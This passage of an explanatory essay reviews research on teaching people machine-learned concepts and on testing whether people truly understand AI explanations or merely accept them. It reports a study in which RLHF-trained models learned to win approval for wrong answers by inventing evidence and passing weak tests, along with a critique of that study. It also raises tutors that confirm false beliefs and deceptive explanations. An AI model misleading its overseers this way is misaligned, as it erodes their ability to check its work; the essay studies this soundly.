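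The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of players. In half the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs that had trained on 1,000 networks. Later players saw the scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing which were programs. In the groups without programs, only one of 600 people discovered the best strategy. In all 15 groups with programs, people in the next generation learned it, and in nine groups it survived in every later generation. Between 30% and 50% of the people in each of these later generations described the strategy in writing, so at least some of them were not just copying moves.

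This is stronger evidence of learning than the chess study because it had a control group and many more people. But accepting a loss now for a larger gain later was hardly a new idea to the participants. Brinkmann and colleagues designed the task to meet three conditions they think a machine's strategy must satisfy to spread: people rarely find it themselves, they can learn it easily, and they can see that it works better. They contrast this with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes better than people can but has not yet given scientists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

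Teaching can also fail even when the explanation sounds good. The computer scientist Donald Michie used the term "ultra-strong" for machine learning that improves people's own performance. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls for AI research systems to meet this standard. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to meet it with explanations written by language models. People learned to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test. If any of eight parts could be faulty, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while a test that separates one part from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits.

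Participants who read the language models' explanations did no better than those who studied examples on their own. Short explanations by experts helped only people who had started out stronger. AI judges had rated the language models' explanations above simpler, hand-written templates of the kind that had worked in earlier studies. The results are exploratory, but they suggest that an explanation can look thorough but contain more than learners can use. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020), an earlier experiment with simple two-person games, found that people given a machine's theory that was too demanding did significantly worse than people who had no help.

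### Why a new concept may need a new word

The grandmasters could learn the concepts without names for them because they had spent years looking at chess positions. But people need a way to refer to a machine's concept if they want to discuss it with each other or ask the machine about it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt and colleagues argue for new words (neologisms) for machine concepts that people need to learn or human concepts that people want to teach machines.

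Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in existing words might always replace a new word, but say it would be too cumbersome. If people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one, they could hardly talk about houseboats or courthouses. A good word also leaves out the right amount of detail. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. "Doomscrolling" caught on because it is specific enough to be informative and general enough to come up often.

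This is a good argument for new words, but people can learn a word without grasping the concept. Kim's example is *jeong*, the Korean word for an affection that grows over time. A listener could repeat the definition and still not know whether two colleagues who have bickered across the same desk for ten years have *jeong*. To judge that, the listener would need examples as well as the cultural background. Similarly, a nurse who hears a new word for the robot's pattern would need to see afternoons with and without the pattern to recognize it.

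### How a model learns a new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model. A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The researchers added one new embedding, which started as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding. They collected questions that ended with "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and paired them with answers that showed a concept, such as flattery. Training adjusted only the new embedding, to make these answers more likely than the model's usual ones.

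Because nothing else changes, the model behaves as before whenever the new word is absent. To measure what the word does, the researchers calculated how far it moved the model's answers towards the training examples:

share of gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of training examples − usual score)

For example, the model's usual answers averaged 787 words, and the short answers in the training examples averaged 90. With the new word for "short", the model closed 105% of this gap, so its answers averaged about 55 words.

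The model can also describe the new word, although its training included no descriptions. When the researchers asked about a word they had trained to produce wrong answers, the model replied that such answers showed "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Such descriptions could be made up, so the researchers substituted them for the new word and checked whether the model's answers changed in the same way, a test they call plug-in evaluation. They tested single-word synonyms from the model and longer descriptions that a second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, summarized from the first model's answers to 12 questions.

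| What the answers should show | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Brevity | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong information | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

On average, the long descriptions worked almost as well as the words, but a description can score high without being accurate. The description for wrong answers called for random characters, misspellings and unfinished sentences, which is a cruder way of being wrong than giving a false answer. The researchers also suspect that for "like", the second model may have relied on how often the word appeared in the answers rather than on the first model's description.

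### Descriptions that only machines understand

When Hewitt and colleagues asked the model for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, its list included "lack". They then asked it for "a lack answer", and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words machine-only synonyms, because the words affect models in a way that people would not expect.

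"Lack" therefore does fairly well in plug-in evaluation but would mislead anyone who read it as an explanation. The evaluation shows whether a description controls a model. To find out whether a description teaches people anything, researchers would have to test whether people who read it could recognize the concept in new answers. The study had no human learners, and most of its concepts, such as brevity and flattery, already had good names.

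The concept closest to a machine's own was "likely", which describes an answer that a Gemini model gives a higher probability than it gives a reference answer. It would be hard to describe what such answers have in common. The new word produced them 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt. This is useful for controlling a model, but a person doesn't learn from it which answers are likely under Gemini.

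Later work found that models don't always describe what they have learned in usable terms. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, report that a model asked about a new word sometimes makes up more words. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a similar method with learned prompts and found that the model often fell back on a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant". Another limitation of the original method is that the model can read the new word but not write it. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, extended the method so that a model can use the word in its own answers, which a conversation about the concept would require.

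### A tutor that keeps track of the learner

A description written for everyone can't be tailored to what a particular person already knows. Kim and colleagues propose agentic interpretability, which could solve this by having a language model teach through conversation. The model would use its understanding of the learner to offer help without waiting for them to ask the right question.

A tutor needs a picture of what the learner understands to avoid guessing what to explain or explaining everything. That picture lets the tutor choose tasks in what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development, which the learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might infer that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, introduce a concept under the name "super_chess_37", and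 choose puzzles that start from what the player can already do. Unlike the grandmasters in the study, the player could ask why another move fails.

A tutor at the hospital could work the same way. Suppose a building manager correctly predicts the jams that follow shift changes but misses those that follow long lift waits. The tutor could show her pairs of afternoons that differ only in lift waits, then move on to door openings once her predictions improve.

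This proposal has no experimental results yet, and testing it will be difficult. The learner's questions shape the lesson, so two people who start from the same prompt may have very different conversations. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that this makes results hard to reproduce and causes hard to isolate. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models to stand in for learners in some tests, and asking the tutor for a written summary that others can check. But in Ai's circuit study, AI judges' ratings did not predict what people learned, so relying on AI judges alone would be risky.

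### A good teacher can also mislead

A tutor that identifies what someone misunderstands could also predict which false explanations they would accept. Suppose the manager believes that jams follow visiting hours. The tutor could show her only the afternoons when this was true, and she would leave satisfied but still mistaken. If its training rewarded satisfying learners, the tutor could learn to confirm what they already believed without intending to deceive them.

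Kim and colleagues recommend their method mainly for cooperative models, but they also suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its activations, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers saw inside it. This could expose some lies, but only if the researchers understood the activations well enough to notice a contradiction.

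A simpler precaution is to keep the tutor from choosing the test. The hospital could draw afternoons at random from its records and see whether the manager predicts the jams better than before. This would expose the flaw in the lesson about visiting hours if the records included enough afternoons when visiting hours and jams did not coincide. It would not show whether the robot relies on the pattern the manager has learned.

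### Concepts that cost too much to learn

Kim said in her talk that coaches can spend months teaching players at this level one new thing. Some of what AlphaZero does may be beyond even these players. In one puzzle, a grandmaster thought its move looked too risky because it was safe only if White had calculated a long series of replies correctly. People can learn the idea behind such a move without being able to calculate well enough to use it safely.

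A concept can also be learnable but not worth learning. In another position, AlphaZero played a move that forced a draw. A grandmaster called it "practically definitely a wrong move" because Black could have played on without risk and hoped for a mistake. AlphaZero had trained against an opponent as strong as itself, so its training did not favor a difficult draw over an easy one. People play against opponents who get tired and make mistakes, so playing on can win them the game.

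The effort of teaching also depends on how many people have to learn. If the robot's pattern takes six hours to learn, teaching 200 hospital staff would take 1,200 hours, and an update to the robot might make the lesson outdated. Teaching three managers, who could then warn everyone else, would take 18 hours. The other staff would then rely on the managers' judgment, much as people rely on a machine-found proof that someone else has checked.

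An audience member at Kim's talk pointed out that however much people learn, the concepts they haven't learned may include some that matter for safety. Kim agreed that people will never learn all of an AI's concepts, since even two people don't share all of theirs. It is also hard to choose what to learn first when nobody yet knows what the remaining concepts are. Teaching can therefore supplement restrictions on what an agent may do, but not replace them.

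### The same word with different meanings

Hewitt and colleagues hope that an unfamiliar word will remind people that a machine's concept differs from their own, but the reminder may wear off as the word becomes familiar. Another member of Kim's audience asked how to stop people from replacing a difficult concept with a simpler one, as many researchers do with p-values, a standard statistical measure that they regularly misinterpret despite their training. Kim said she had no answer and that researchers need to study people as well as machines.

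Suppose the hospital staff call the robot's pattern a "prejam", and a nurse comes to use the word for any busy afternoon. Over 100 afternoons, she and the robot might compare like this:

| | Robot: prejam | Robot: no prejam |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse: prejam | 15 | 5 |
| Nurse: no prejam | 5 | 75 |

They agree on 90 afternoons, so she has little reason to suspect they mean different things. But she misses a quarter of the prejams the robot detects, and a quarter of those she reports are just busy afternoons. She needs to see the quiet afternoons that end in a jam and the busy ones that don't. More practice on typical afternoons wouldn't help, because she already gets those right.

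## Testing whether people understand an agent or only accept what it says

A nurse may agree with a hospital robot on 90 afternoons out of 100, or find its explanations convincing, and still misunderstand what it is doing. To tell understanding from acceptance, researchers need situations in which the two lead to different answers. They usually ask people to predict something the agent hasn't done yet.

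### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets a person predict the agent's answers when the question changes. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a language model whether dolphins swim. The model says yes, because all aquatic animals swim. The user would then expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If the model says they don't, its explanation has misled the user about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

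To run the test, a researcher shows a participant a question, the agent's answer and its explanation. She then changes the question, asks the participant to predict the new answer, and compares the prediction with what the agent actually says. Participants should predict the agent's answer even when they expect it to be wrong. Other participants do the same without the explanation, since people can often guess the new answer from the old one. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two predictions as:

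without the explanation: P(x, y, x′)

with the explanation: P(x, y, e, x′)

Here x is the original question, y the agent's answer, e the explanation and x′ the changed question. P is the person or program making the prediction. The explanation's value is the difference in accuracy between the two. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this difference by the room for improvement:

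normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If nurses correctly predict the robot's route on 60% of afternoons without an explanation and 70% with one, the normalized gain is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%. A negative gain means the explanation misled them.

The result depends heavily on how the researcher changes the question. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model that says a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. If the new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a participant needs to know what the model thinks a dollar bill weighs, which the explanation doesn't mention. The agent's answers may also vary between tries, so Karvonen and colleagues ran their models 30 times on each version of a prompt. They counted a change to the prompt as mattering if it shifted how often a behavior occurred by at least 50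 percentage points, and as not mattering if the shift was 15 points or less.

### News summaries and medical advice

Nobody can predict a whole news summary word for word, so Limpijankit and colleagues broke each explanation into separate points and checked how many appeared in the model's next output. If one point is that a summary should include the key event, the model's summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics should mention the ceremony. They called the share of points that appeared "precision". Their "generality" score was higher when an explanation applied to more varied inputs. The table gives the results for GPT-4 Turbo.

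| Task | When the model wrote its explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summary | Before the output | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summary | After the output | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | Before the output | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | After the output | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models describe a general skill better than a judgment that depends on detailed knowledge. One small detail can change medical advice. Someone who gets chest pain during exercise might be told to warm up longer, but if they mention that they just started taking a high-caffeine supplement, they might be told to stop taking it.

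The study had no condition without explanations, and almost any competent summary mentions the key event, so readers might have predicted this anyway. The human annotators checked whether each point appeared in the new input and output, but didn't make predictions themselves. The results therefore show how closely a model keeps to its explanations, which limits how useful the explanations can be, but they don't show how much people learn from them.

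### Much more confident, slightly more accurate

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 student volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and a "robot's" answer, which came from GPT-4, and predicted its answer to a follow-up question. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a short reason. In a second phase, they saw the model's explanation as well.

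Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. There were 100 questions of each type:

| How the follow-up question was made | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote it | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| GPT-4 wrote it | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Llama 3.3 wrote it | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Reversing an assumption | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Adding background facts | 76% | 82% | +6 |
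| Replacing a key term | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Changing a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% | +2 |

Guessing would score about 50%, so the 36% for reversed assumptions means people had a wrong idea of how the model would react, and the explanations did little to correct it. Judging by their written reasons, participants often succeeded when the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question. Explanations helped less when they didn't cover a condition that the follow-up changed. One participant noted that the explanation read "if all conditions align", but the new question had changed the conditions.

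Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because a detail in the explanation sounded relevant. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would label police work dangerous.

The same participants seem to have taken part in both phases, and no separate group repeated the task without explanations. Even this small gain could therefore be partly due to practice.

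### How many answers a test needs

A two-point gain could easily be luck. If two groups each give n independent answers and are right with a probability of about p, the standard error of the difference between them is:

√(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

With p at 0.62 and 400 answers per condition, the standard error of the difference between conditions is 0.034. A gain of 0.02 is about 0.6 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two before they rule out chance. But the result can't show that explanations are useless, because it is also compatible with a true gain of almost 0.09.

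Hong and Roth had 700 questions in each phase, but answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. If each person gives m answers with a correlation of r between them, n answers are worth only n / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent ones. With 25 answers each and a correlation of just 0.03, 700 answers are worth about 407. (Testing the same people twice can make the comparison more precise, but it brings in the practice effect.)

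To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of d, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each condition needs about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Detecting a five-point gain takes 7.84 × 0.471 / 0.0025, or roughly 1,480, independent answers per condition. If each person gives 25 answers and the correlation is the same, that means about 100 people per condition. Detecting a two-point gain would take more than 9,000 independent answers per condition.

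### Language models in place of people

Tests of this size are expensive, so researchers often have language models make the predictions. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, most of them about patients, employees or bank customers whose descriptions differed in one or two features. The explanations improved five other models' accuracy in predicting the answers by 4 to 11 percentage points on average, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. The normalized gain for people, calculated from Hong and Roth's figures, was about 5%, though the questions were quite different.

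For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The predictors did slightly worse, which the researchers take as evidence that a model's explanations of its own answers contain information about it that other models' explanations don't. But the substitutes still gave about 90% of the original benefit, so most of the gain came from having a sensible argument for the answer, whichever model wrote it. A study with people could include the same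 comparison.

Results from language models may not carry over to people. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved a weaker AI judge's predictions by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15, but people's by only two. One reason for the gap is that the AI judges could decline to answer, which counted as a mistake, while people had to guess every time. In one condition, the weaker judge's overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, mainly because it attempted 91% of the questions instead of 57%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. AI and human predictions matched on only about 60% of the questions.

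An AI judge may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how a simpler program would sort texts, such as biographies by occupation. On several sets of texts, the models were right more than 70% of the time without seeing any explanation or example of the program's decisions. For one group of occupations, one explanation method listed "teeth" and "D.D.S." as signs that someone was a dentist, while another listed only "Professor" and "Ph.D." as signs that someone wasn't. The two methods scored exactly the same, apparently because the models had already learned what dentists do.

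Hiding the names of the occupations created a new problem, because the best-scoring "explanation" then just revealed which hidden label stood for which occupation. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an empty explanation for comparison. They also recommend using more cases in which the program makes mistakes, since people and models can't predict those just by knowing the right answer.

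### Explanations that make mistakes more acceptable

Other experiments test whether people follow an AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. Three-quarters of the participants also saw explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

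The explanations didn't make people significantly more accurate. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction, and much of the increase across the explanation groups came from cases where the AI was wrong. This last finding came from an unplanned analysis, so it needs confirming. These explanations were written in good faith, but Danry and colleagues (2025), whom Marusich and colleagues cite, found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones.

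*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, either in words or as a map of the parts of the picture that mattered most. They could change their answer after each of the last two steps.

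| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it did not improve their accuracy. As in Hong and Roth's study, confidence was a poor guide to whether an explanation had helped.

### Training on people's approval

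If people approve convincing mistakes, training on their approval may produce more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models with rewards based on human judgments or designed to imitate them. One task was to answer questions about long stories and argue for the answers, and the other was to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

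Training the models raised people's approval of their outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly raised the share of outputs that were correct. In one version of the story task, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards. The trained models sometimes invented evidence from the story. Their programs often passed the simple tests that people wrote but failed harder ones.

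Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the original study's training. The code cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model didn't have enough information to find the right answer. The reward model, which scored the answers, was never given the stories, so it could reward an argument for being plausible but couldn't check whether it was correct. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

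Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with people. They also accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. The original experiment still shows that a model can learn to win approval for wrong answers when its reward can't detect mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

### Helping people find the mistake

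Explanations can also help people reject wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

| What people saw | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
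| Answer and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Overall accuracy is 0.6 times the second column plus 0.4 times the third. The AI's explanations added 24 points, 16 from people accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. People who saw the explanations did better than the 60% they would have scored by accepting every answer, but they left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

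A likely reason is that people can check a verbal argument against the text of a logic question, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to check. But the explanations for the puzzles came from an older model, so the type of task may not be the only reason. Each group also had only 20 people.

Other kinds of help get people to check answers themselves. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which explanations made people rely more on a language model, while links to sources helped them reject its wrong answers. Questions that prompted people to reason about an answer made them better at spotting flawed claims. Measures that made people stop and think reduced their reliance on bad advice, but users liked them less. A hospital that used a satisfaction survey to choose between explanations might therefore pick one that does less to help people reject bad advice.

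Debate adds a second AI that argues for the other answer. Chandna and colleagues contrast the faulty training with an earlier experiment whose title states its result, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Its judges couldn't read the whole story either, but they had several other sources of information for checking an argument. An opponent has a reason to point out invented evidence, while a single AI defending its own answer does not. This helps only if the judge can tell which AI is right about the evidence.

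### Accepting a proof before anyone understands it

Sometimes people have good reason to accept a result they don't understand. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems it is extremely hard to get even slightly closer to the best solution than a standard method does. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the ones before. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that no human seemed to have understood the proof yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, texted him that it felt "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics".

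Other proofs are too long for anyone to read in full. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and that the Lean version has 17.4 million lines. Reading one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months. When OpenAI's model proved that the equations for fluid flow can predict infinite speeds, Scientific American wrote that the check in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

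Mathematicians can rely on these results because Lean's check doesn't depend on how convincing the proof sounds. They still must confirm that the Lean statement means what they think it means. Until they understand the proof, they can't use its ideas on another problem or predict what the model would try next, so they would do badly on a test of counterfactual simulatability even though they are right to accept the theorem.

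An agent's beliefs about the world seldom come with such a guarantee. A program might prove that the hospital robot's schedule never sends two robots to the same lift at once, provided they keep to certain speeds. The staff could accept this without following the proof, but someone would have to check that the robots keep to those speeds. A proof also can't show that a school group is standing in the east corridor.

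### What a sound test reports

For most of what an agent believes, people need to know when to trust it. A sound test should measure how well they predict the agent's behavior in cases they haven't seen. If a robot takes its usual route on 90% of afternoons, a nurse can score 90% by always predicting that route. Researchers should choose a set of afternoons on which the robot changes its route about half the time, and compare nurses who saw its explanations with nurses who didn't.

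The test should also report calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. A rating of 4 out of 5 can't be compared directly with a success rate, so participants should give probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose two nurses are each right on 62 of 100 afternoons:

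| Stated confidence | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 62% | 0.62 × 0.38² + 0.38 × 0.62² | 0.24 |
| Always 90% | 0.62 × 0.10² + 0.38 × 0.90² | 0.31 |

Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would score 0.25. The second nurse does worse than that, although she predicts the route correctly as often as the first nurse.

Researchers should also plant errors, such as a false report that a corridor is closed, and record how often people reject them. The 2018 model reconciliation studies included no faulty plans, so they couldn't test this. Suppose explanations raise nurses' acceptance of true reports from 75% to 90%, and of false ones from 45% to 70%. The gap between the two rates has shrunk from 30 points to 20, so the nurses are worse at telling true reports from false ones. It is best to run such a test in a simulation, where a false report can't delay a patient.

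The error rate matters too. The AI was wrong on four in ten of the questions Cohen and colleagues chose, which probably kept people alert. Users may stop checking a robot that is wrong only once in 100 reports. A test with that error rate is more realistic, but 1,480 answers would include only about 15 errors.

Finally, researchers should report results separately for different groups of people. All of Hong and Roth's participants were students, and 18 of the 28 rated their familiarity with language models at the top of the scale. Hospital porters might gain more or less from the same explanations. If explanations raised managers' accuracy by 15 points and lowered porters' by five, a test with equal numbers of each would show an average gain of five points, and the hospital might give the explanations to everyone. Detecting a five-point change in either group would take about 1,480 independent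 answers per condition from that group, so researchers need to decide before the test which groups they most need to know about.
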